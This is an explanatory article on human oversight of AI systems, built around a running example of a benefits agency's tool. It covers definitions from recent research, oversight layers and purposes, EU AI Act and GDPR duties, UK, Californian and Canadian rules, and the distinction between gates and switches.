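# Human oversight of AI systems: what it requires, why law struggles to specify it, and what philosophy contributes

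## What is human oversight of an AI system, and what is it for?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system while it is in use, and can intervene, to reduce the risks it creates. A radiologist who checks a scan-reading program's findings before anyone acts on them is exercising oversight, and so is the safety driver in a self-driving test car. The idea is older than modern AI, and engineers and psychologists have studied for decades how people supervise automatic systems in aircraft, nuclear power stations and factories. Oversight now matters more in law, because the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires it for the AI systems the Act classes as high-risk.

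### A running example and the basic terms

An imaginary public agency receives 1,000 applications a day for unemployment benefit. An AI tool compares each application with tax and employment records, then recommends granting it, refusing it or investigating further. One official has the job of overseeing the tool. If the official read every application in an eight-hour day without a break, they would have about 29 seconds for each.

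The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the AI Act's terms for the organisations in this example. The *provider* is whoever develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In this case, the provider is the software company behind the tool. The *deployer* is whoever uses the system under its own authority, in this case the agency. An agency that builds a tool for its own use is both. The official is the *overseer*, the person assigned to monitor the system and intervene.

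A *high-risk AI system* is one that falls into a category to which the Act attaches its main duties, including human oversight. The benefits tool is high-risk: *Essential Services*, a European Commission guidance page on this part of the Act, lists as an example a system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit. A system that only flags suspicious applications also counts, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. A program that only translates applications from a foreign language is not subject to the high-risk duties, because the translation does not determine who is eligible.

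The benefits tool makes only one recommendation per application. An *AI agent* pursues a goal by planning and taking many actions with little step-by-step instruction. An agent used by the same agency might write to applicants for missing documents, query other databases and suspend payments. The official would then have to watch a stream of actions instead of reviewing a list of recommendations.

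Two of the many ways oversight can fail come up throughout the literature. *Rubber-stamping* is approving a system's outputs without judging them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's outputs. An official with automation bias reads an application, but the tool's recommendation has already influenced how they interpret it. An official who rubber-stamps may not trust the tool at all and may approve its outputs only to meet a quota.

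Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how quotas can undermine human oversight. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax data, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, analysed the scheme in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It reports that staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Training those staff to resist automation bias would probably have changed little.

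An official who rubber-stamps an AI tool's outputs approves everything, but so does a careful official on a day when the tool makes no mistakes. A log full of approvals is therefore weak evidence of whether the oversight was careful. According to Baum and Laux (2026) in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, the difference is that the careful official would have stopped a defective output.

### A working definition, part by part

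*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent definition of human oversight, developed from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Slightly condensed, the definition is as follows. Human oversight is a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It often works within distributed organisational structures. It requires one or more people to monitor the system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. It is effective to the degree that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

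Kevin Baum, Markus Langer and Johann Laux helped write that definition. With Sarah Sterz and other colleagues, they have written much of the recent conceptual work on oversight, and the EDPS takes its definition from a 2024 paper by Sterz and others. Because these texts are not independent of one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number would suggest.

Oversight must be *deliberate*, so someone must designate the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation. A clerk who notices a strange refusal by chance helps the applicant, but the agency cannot count that as oversight.

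*Distributed* means that several people, or even several organisations, may share the work. One operator might watch single outputs while a specialist reviews borderline cases and the developers study the system's behaviour over time. Sharing the work also creates a risk that each overseer will leave a problem to another. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system, where writing down who did what revealed two formally designated overseers.

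To *monitor* a system is to keep checking what it does against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. To *intervene* can mean correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, or having the system retrained or redesigned. Intervening requires enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. Between monitoring and intervening, the overseer assesses the risk and decides what to do, and may properly decide to leave the output alone.

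The word *effective* ties the definition to outcomes. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and Gaube and colleagues measure oversight by the same two quantities. The definition sets no threshold for "sufficiently". In a checklist for EU institutions, the EDPS (2026) makes it depend on the stakes: processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight, while lighter arrangements may be enough for other processing.

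### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers. In their hospital example, an AI tool examines head CT scans for bleeding, marks suspect regions and gives each scan a probability score. The tool can harm patients by missing a bleed, delaying a diagnosis or prompting unnecessary treatment.

The radiologist who reports on the scans works in the *real-time* layer, watching outputs as they arrive. They can override or change a single output before it does damage, for instance by correcting an error in the AI-generated report on one patient. The radiologist is also the tool's user. Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can fill at the same time, though Baum and Laux regard the overlap as a problem that designers have to deal with.

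In the *systemic* layer, senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers review figures gathered over weeks or months to check how often the tool raises alerts, how often clinicians override it, and whether its performance has drifted since installation. They look for patterns that can't be seen in a single case, such as worse results for a particular group of patients. They can retrain the model, redesign the interface, change the hospital's procedures or suspend the tool.

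In the *compliance* layer, compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies compare audit findings and incident reports with the hospital's legal and contractual duties. They can order retraining, restrict the tool's use or withdraw its certification.

The layers depend on one another. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same false alarm can correct every affected report, but cannot retrain the model and has to pass the problem on. The benefits official, who reads one refusal at a time, could work conscientiously for a year and never notice that the tool refuses applicants from one district twice as often as applicants from elsewhere. The EDPS calls real-time oversight the most consequential kind because a person can still act before the output takes effect. This is true for an individual case, but real-time oversight does not address a fault that shows up only in the totals.

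### Three levels of success

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. The least demanding is *handover*, in which the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In the hospital, the radiologist would read the scans unaided if the images never reached the AI server. The radiologist has to understand the situation well enough to take over safely, but does not have to find a hidden mistake.

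*Error detection* requires more of the overseer. The tool appears to be working but its output is wrong, and the overseer has to notice this and decide whether to override it. Success depends on whether the error is detectable, on the overseer's skill, and on whether a workable intervention exists.

*Synergy* means that the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough that human and AI together do better than either would alone. An invented example shows how this differs from error detection. If a tool misjudges 10 scans out of 100, and a radiologist catches 6 of those errors but also overrules the tool on 8 scans it had judged correctly, the pair makes 12 errors where the tool alone would have made 10. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research in which people rely too heavily on algorithmic advice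 in some settings and dismiss it in others. An agency that counts only the mistakes its overseer catches will miss the correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrules.

### What oversight is for

The definition above and the AI Act both take reducing risk as the goal of oversight, and the Act names risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. People who call for human oversight often want other things from it too. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that a human in an automated decision process might play, and complain that policymakers rarely say which they mean. Three purposes matter most for the benefits official: catching errors, making someone accountable, and bringing human judgement and dignity into decisions about people. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), who work outside the Baum and Langer group, arrive at three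 similar purposes.

One purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. Without any human involvement, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody was checking, charged those who did not reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these automated findings to be wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. An error rate of 44% is still terrible, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with, so the gap does not cleanly measure what the reviewers contributed.

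The tool can also make different kinds of error. It may have a fact wrong. It may be right about the average case but wrong about this one, as when a program that estimates surgical risk assumes that blood transfusions are available and the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Or it may reproduce a bias in its data. The overseer needs time and knowledge of the case to catch the first two kinds, but may not be able to see bias without totals across many cases. Corrêa and colleagues record the standard objections to relying on a human overseer, which are that overseers defer to the system and have too little time and knowledge to challenge it. They still think regulators prefer the extra safeguard to none.

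**Making someone accountable.** An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or punish it. Corrêa and colleagues describe oversight as a way to keep a human answerable for what happens. Crootof and colleagues hold that responsibility may legitimately rest on the human who has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An organisation can also assign responsibility to someone who has none of these, and then the overseer's main function is to take the blame. Oversight can make someone accountable without catching errors. If someone signs every refusal, an applicant knows whom to complain about, even if the signer has never caught a mistake.

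One purpose of human oversight is to bring judgement and dignity into the decision. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a student whose marks keep falling. A teacher who talks to the student may learn of an undiagnosed illness, or of younger siblings to look after, and can then extend a deadline or arrange support, whereas a rigid standard would penalise the student. An essay on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, similarly argues that people in court should have their case heard by someone who can grasp at first hand the "brutal need resulting from the loss of benefits".

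Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the dignity argument. On the strong version, a machine that makes a significant decision about a person treats that person as an object, and a human presence is itself a form of respect. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite". The weak version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, values the human for what the human does, such as hearing the applicant's side, giving reasons and adjusting the result to the circumstances. If the weak version is right, an official who never speaks to applicants and cannot depart from the tool's criteria adds little dignity. However, an official who adjusts every case gives up the consistency of treating like cases alike.

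Some reasons for having an overseer are less respectable. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many human overseers are there mainly to show that somebody has done something about the risks. Laux notes evidence that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, and warns that this trust is misplaced, and possibly harmful, if the oversight does not work. *Humanwashing* (2026) repeats a harsher charge, that oversight policies give agencies a loophole for adopting flawed algorithms and avoiding accountability for the harm. That charge applies to any agency that cannot say what purpose its overseer serves, though not to every case of oversight.

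In the benefits agency, the official would need to spend the same eight hours differently for each purpose. To catch errors, the official might do best to skip the routine approvals and study the doubtful refusals. To be fairly accountable for all 1,000 decisions, the official would have to examine each one properly, which can't be done in 29 seconds. If the official spends twenty minutes talking with each applicant who faces refusal, the day has time for only 24 conversations.

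## What do current laws ask for?

Laws can require human oversight or restrict decisions made without it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them, and requires deployers to appoint someone to do so. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that no human has really made. An organisation avoids this restriction entirely if a person genuinely makes the decision. The benefits agency and its one official have to deal with both laws.

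### What the provider has to build

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the AI Act's main provision on human oversight as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provision has five paragraphs, and the amendments of summer 2026 did not change their wording.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it for as long as it is in use. A benefits tool that showed the official only the word "refuse", with no way to open the tax records behind it, would fail this requirement however diligent the official was. Much of the difficulty in applying the article arises because it does not define "effectively".

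Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, caseworkers might start treating the tool's "investigate further" flag as grounds for refusal, which the provider never intended but could easily have foreseen. Oversight matters most where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so a provider can't offer a human overseer in place of an accurate tool.

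Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider may use either or both of two types of measure, and must work them out before the system goes on the market. One type is built into the system, where technically feasible. For example, the benefits tool might prevent the official from recording a rejection until they have opened the file. The other type consists of measures for the deployer to carry out, such as following an instruction that a second caseworker read every refusal involving a disputed address.

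Paragraph 4 is the most concrete part of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer has five abilities:

- **Understanding and monitoring (a).** The overseer can grasp what the system does well and badly, and can spot anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. If the tool misreads foreign payslips, the official needs to know before the first one arrives.
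- **Awareness of automation bias (b).** The overseer stays alert to the pull of the system's output. The text singles out systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers, as the benefits tool does. This is a modest demand, because an official can know all about automation bias and still be subject to it.
- **Interpretation (c).** The overseer can read the output correctly. If the screen shows "refuse, 0.71", the official should know whether 0.71 is the estimated chance that the claim is invalid or only a measure of how closely it resembles past refusals.
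- **Override (d).** In any particular situation, the overseer can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output.
- **Interruption (e).** The overseer can intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. For the benefits tool, a safe state might be one in which waiting claims pass to human staff and current payments continue. Simply switching the tool off could leave 1,000 people a day without an answer.

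The provider must give the official these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple tool may need less than a complex one. Paragraph 4 also doesn't oblige the official to use them. A provider could comply in full even if its customer's staff approve everything without reading it.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. No other part of Article 14 sets a number of people or requires their agreement before the deployer acts.

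Paragraph 5 has a wide exception. The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do the most damage in these fields because it may lead to an arrest or a deportation. The rest of Article 14 still binds the provider. Article 26 separately bars police who search recorded footage from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

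### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers. The central duty is to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Each of these words could matter to the benefits official. An official who doesn't know the rules on unemployment benefit lacks competence, and one whose manager reverses every override lacks authority, even if the software has an override button. "Support" is the vaguest term and probably the one that would have to cover time. Article 26 sets no maximum caseload, so an agency that gives one official 1,000 applications a day would not break any numerical limit. It also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. A regulator would have to argue that 29 seconds per application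 cannot amount to the necessary support, or that the agency has ignored the tool's instructions for use, which Article 26 also obliges deployers to follow. The second argument is much easier to make if the provider has included a realistic reviewing time in the instructions.

The other duties in Article 26 extend beyond the individual overseer:

- The deployer must monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.
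- After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, followed by the importer or distributor and the authorities.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months.
- An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them.
- A public authority must not use a system that is missing from the EU's register when registration is required.
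- A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people so.

The European Union weakened a related duty in 2026. Article 4 of the Act had required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires them only to take measures that support AI literacy, and expressly does not require them to guarantee any individual's level. Article 26 still requires the person assigned to oversee a high-risk system to have the "necessary" competence, so the agency could not defend an untrained overseer by citing the weaker rule for staff in general.

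### When these duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, adopted on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, replaced that date with two later ones. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates.

The duties apply from **2 December 2027** to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and remote biometric identification. This group includes the benefits tool. The duties apply from **2 August 2028** to Annex I systems, which are AI systems that are, or form part of, products already subject to EU safety law. A hospital's scan-reading tool would normally fall into this group as a medical device.

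A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers new units of the same unchanged model. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. If the benefits agency installs its tool in 2026 and nobody redesigns it, the official could work until August 2030 without a right to training or support under Article 26.

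The duties themselves may also change for product-based systems. The amending regulation lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where existing product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

EU legislators justified the delay by citing missing technical standards, missing guidance and national authorities that did not yet exist. Standards matter because if a provider follows an officially recognised one, its system is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first recognised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others, including the one on oversight, were still in development.

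The legal scholar Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time. That seems right for oversight, because a provider preparing for December 2027 has to interpret the same five paragraphs as it would have for August 2026. The extra sixteen months will help only if the standard defines "effectively" precisely enough for a designer to build to it.

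### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Until the AI Act's duties begin, the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, is the main EU law on whether a human must take part in a decision about a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea of requiring human involvement to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone.

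Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a decision relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

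The scope of Article 22 depends almost entirely on the word "solely". If a single click by a human were enough, any organisation could avoid the article by hiring someone to approve its automated decisions. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful and not a token review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

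If the benefits agency's official truly weighs each refusal, Article 22 does not apply. If the official approves refusals at 29 seconds each without judging them, the agency is making solely automated decisions, even if the official is formally the decision-maker, and it needs one of the three exceptions. The agency has no contract with the applicants, and consent means little from people who need the money. It would therefore need a law that authorises automated refusals and contains its own safeguards.

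### SCHUFA and the rulings after it

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that it merely produced the score and the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that division of labour on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's step counted, because the credit agency would then owe no explanation under Article 22 and the bank could not give one without knowing how the score was produced.

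SCHUFA matters for human oversight because it means that an earlier automated step can be the real decision, even when a person takes the last step. The case concerned private contracts, and courts would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to a recommendation inside a public agency. That would not be a large extension if officials there refuse nearly everyone the tool flags for refusal.

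The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". Neither a high rate of agreement nor a log full of approvals would prove much by itself. A court would need to look at what the official read, how long they had and what happened when they disagreed with the system.

A ruling of 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, strengthened the position of people who want to challenge a decision. It requires organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they want to withhold something as a trade secret, they must submit it to the authority or court, which decides whether they may. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information. An organisation can hardly comply unless someone there, or at its supplier, understands what the system did.

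### A large fine, and a reform still under negotiation

In the biggest recent case under Article 22, no human oversaw the decisions. The European Data Protection Board, a body of European data protection authorities, summarised the Dutch authority's findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. They also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and deactivated them permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were suspended. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France.

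Uber has appealed. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

Even if the fine survives, it will not show how much human review is enough. *Automated decisions*, from the French regulator CNIL, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so the case does not test whether it would be enough for staff to glance at each decision. The Dutch authority has begun to address that question in draft guidance from March 2025. According to the trade site PPC Land, the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted.

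In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and clarifying that an organisation can rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. The proposal came in the same package as the AI Act amendments, which became law in July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The member states agreed a negotiating position on the GDPR changes on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that talks with the Parliament still lay ahead. The existing Article 22 remained in force at that point.

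### The United Kingdom: "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles apply from 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively.

The statute now contains the test that the EU leaves to guidelines and courts. A decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

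The larger change concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The EU rule makes these decisions unlawful unless an exception applies. UK law generally allows them if the organisation provides four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. Inside Privacy quotes the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, as describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British benefits agency could therefore openly automate many refusals, and an official might deal with an applicant only after they had been wrongly refused.

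The statute does not specify what makes human involvement meaningful. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance issued for consultation on 31 March, is meant to provide this detail, and a statutory code of practice will follow. Lawyers have already derived a working test from the law and the regulator's statements. A briefing published by Chambers tells employers that a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change the outcome. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* distinguishes a reviewer with discretion to alter the decision from one who rubber-stamps it.

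Practice seems to lag well behind. On the same day as the draft guidance, the ICO published findings from its work with more than 30 employers on automated recruitment. According to A&O Shearman's summary, employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. Some may have thought the rules on automated decisions did not apply to them. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

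### California: three things a reviewer must do

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025. According to Rijo, businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. The regulations define human involvement as requiring a reviewer to know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, to review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

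California's wording is more exact than the British or EU wording. It resembles points (c) and (d) of Article 14(4) of the AI Act, but the middle requirement goes further because the reviewer has to carry out the analysis, not just be capable of it. An official who fully understands the tool and has full power to overrule it, but never analyses a case, would not count as human involvement in California.

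The definition also narrows the law. Earlier drafts would have covered tools that substantially facilitate a human's decision, but the final version leaves them out, so a business with a qualifying reviewer falls outside the rules on this technology. A business without one must notify people beforehand, explain its use of the technology on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

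The duties apply only to significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They bind businesses but not government bodies, so they would not cover a California benefits agency.

### Canada: more human involvement as the stakes rise

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is nearly the opposite of the Californian rules. It binds federal government departments, not private companies. It is an internal government policy rather than a statute, so the government can change it without Parliament's approval. The Directive covers both systems that make administrative decisions and systems that only support the official making them, so it still applies when a human makes the final decision.

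Before launching a system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. These range from Level I, where the effects on people are slight, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. Systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, humans must take part at defined points and make the final decision. Training requirements also rise with the level.

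For the benefits agency, whether a human must decide would depend on the tool's score. A tool that delays a payment by a few days might fall at Level II and run on its own. A tool whose refusals cause people to lose their homes would belong at a higher level, where a human must make the final decision. The Directive is clear about when a human must decide, but California's definition gives more guidance on how making a decision differs from merely signing off on the tool's output.

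### The five regimes side by side

In the table, "controller" is the data protection term for the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. In the running example, the controller is the agency.

| | What triggers the duty | Who bears it | What the human must be able to do | What proof the law asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk AI system | Provider for design, deployer for staffing and use | Understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias | Provider's technical documentation and instructions; deployer's logs, kept for at least six months |
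| **EU GDPR**, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Controller | Review meaningfully, with authority to change the decision; intervene afterwards if the person asks | No set record of the review; a general duty to demonstrate compliance and explain the logic used |
| **UK GDPR**, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Controller | Influence and change the decision before it takes effect; intervene afterwards if the person asks | No set record of the review; a general duty to demonstrate compliance and inform the person |
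| **California** | A significant decision by technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, a human | Business | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and change the decision | A risk assessment; no set record of the review |
| **Canada** | A federal system that makes or supports administrative decisions | Government department | Take part at defined points and make the final decision (Levels III and IV) | A published impact assessment |

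The triggers create different incentives. Under the EU's Article 22 and the rules in the UK and California, an organisation avoids duties by showing that a human was properly involved, so it has a reason to describe a cursory review as a thorough one. This can harm applicants, because someone refused after a hurried review that barely counts as meaningful has no right under Article 22 to demand a second human review. The AI Act doesn't create this incentive, since the benefits tool remains high-risk however careful the official's review is.

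The five regimes differ much less in the proof they require. They require documents about the system, its risks or its logic, and the AI Act adds logs of the system's operation. None expressly requires an organisation to test whether its reviewer would notice a wrong output, for example by slipping some known errors into the day's 1,000 applications and counting how many the reviewer stops.

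## What place and what abilities make someone an overseer?

An agency that slipped known errors into the day's applications would learn how many its official stops, but not why the others got through or whether anyone in that job could have stopped them. That depends partly on the official's place in the process, meaning what happens to a decision if the official does nothing, and partly on what the official can do from there.

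### Gates and switches

The benefits tool could be set up in two ways. One agency sends no refusal letter until its official clicks "approve". Another sends every refusal at five o'clock unless its official has stopped it. Both officials see the same list. If both go home ill at noon, the first agency sends no more refusals that day, while the second sends every refusal its official had not already stopped.

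Baum and Laux build their account of human involvement on this difference. A *human in the loop* must contribute before the process can produce a decision. A *human on the loop* monitors a process that produces decisions by default, but can prevent, change or override them, or alter the process itself. These definitions describe the process as a whole. In a single case, when the official with the deadline stops a letter, the outcome depends on them as much as it would if they had approved it. But if the official does nothing, the letter goes out only if they are on the loop.

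Engineers have long used a finer scale. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published an influential version with ten levels of automation, from a human who gets no help to a computer that ignores the human. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux point out that this step, which the scale treats as one more increase in the machine's authority, changes the human from a gate, whose approval the action needs, into a switch, which can stop an action that would otherwise go ahead.

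The change affects how the arrangement breaks down under a heavy workload. With a gate, too many cases produce a queue, which managers and applicants soon notice, and the pressure to clear it tempts the official to rubber-stamp. No queue forms with a switch, because decisions go out even if the official hasn't read them.

### When the overseer can step in

Baum and Laux also sort switches by timing. In *synchronous* oversight, the person can act before an output takes effect, however long the delay. This includes an official who checks a batch of refusals held overnight. In *asynchronous* oversight, the person reviews logs every day or week and changes how the system will treat later cases. In *anticipatory* oversight, the person sets limits in advance on what the system may do.

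In their example of an autonomous vehicle, one person can hold several positions at once. If the car needs the driver's confirmation for each lane change, the driver is a gate for lane changes. If the car chooses a route around traffic but lets the driver pick another, the driver is a synchronous switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, but a driver who can adjust beforehand how readily the brakes trigger, perhaps within a legal range, still has anticipatory influence over it.

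Every designer shapes what a product will do, so Baum and Laux distinguish anticipatory oversight from ordinary design. They require the overseer to set limits for a live system in a particular setting, and to be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise those limits. Anticipatory oversight matters most for AI agents that act too fast or too often for anyone to watch.

The benefits official could oversee the tool in all three ways. They could stop tonight's letters, read last week's log and have a threshold changed, or bar the tool from refusing anyone whose address is in dispute. Reading the log comes too late to help the people the tool refused last week, unless they appeal.

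### Whose judgement is it?

Two people in the same place can still think very differently. Baum and Laux call human and machine *complementary* when the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means, and *hybrid* when the person's judgement could not have had the same content without the system.

A judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside the law and the facts of the case is a gate with independent judgement, whereas a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay is a gate who thinks through the system. Switches differ in the same way. A warehouse operator who watches robots on camera can form their own view of what is going wrong. But a clinician who has worked for years with an early-warning system in intensive care may have learned from it what a patient in danger looks like, and will rely on that when deciding whether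 to overrule it.

The clinician's case is the worrying one for oversight, because a check does little good if it shares the blind spots of the system it checks. The same problem can arise from what looks like good practice. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with statistics students. Several tutors liked the work because it taught them how the assistant answers. The researchers warn that making oversight more instructive may also make the overseer more dependent on the system. A benefits official who learned what a suspicious claim looks like mainly from the tool's own flags would have the same problem. This dependence is a matter of degree, and Baum and Laux leave open how to measure it.

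### Does approving decisions count as oversight?

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone with systematic preparation who is in a position to consciously monitor a process and intervene if necessary, in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They conclude that oversight is always an on-the-loop role, meaning that the overseer can intervene but the process does not by default depend on them for each decision. An official who must click "approve" on each refusal is a necessary step in the process, so that task does not make them an overseer.

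Other writers use the words more loosely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists three models of human oversight: in the loop, on the loop and "over the loop", where people set objectives and review overall performance. It describes approving each decision as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, but one that turns into rubber-stamping when the number of decisions rises.

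The stricter conclusion does not follow from Baum and Laux's definition alone. An official who must sign every refusal could be well trained, read each file for as long as necessary and send back the bad ones. This official would monitor, intervene and reduce risk, which is all the definition requires, but would still be a gate. Baum and Laux can reply that the official holds two roles, signatory and overseer. That reply is consistent, but it weakens their claim considerably, because an agency could then satisfy it without changing the official's job.

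The answer also depends on how one divides up the process, as Baum and Laux acknowledge. If the process is "the tool produces a recommendation", it runs without the official, who can overrule the result and is therefore a switch. If the process is "the agency decides a claim", it stops until the official clicks, so the same official is a gate. Baum and Laux give no rule for choosing between these descriptions. Anyone concerned with protecting applicants would naturally choose the process that ends in a decision about the applicant, which makes the official a gate.

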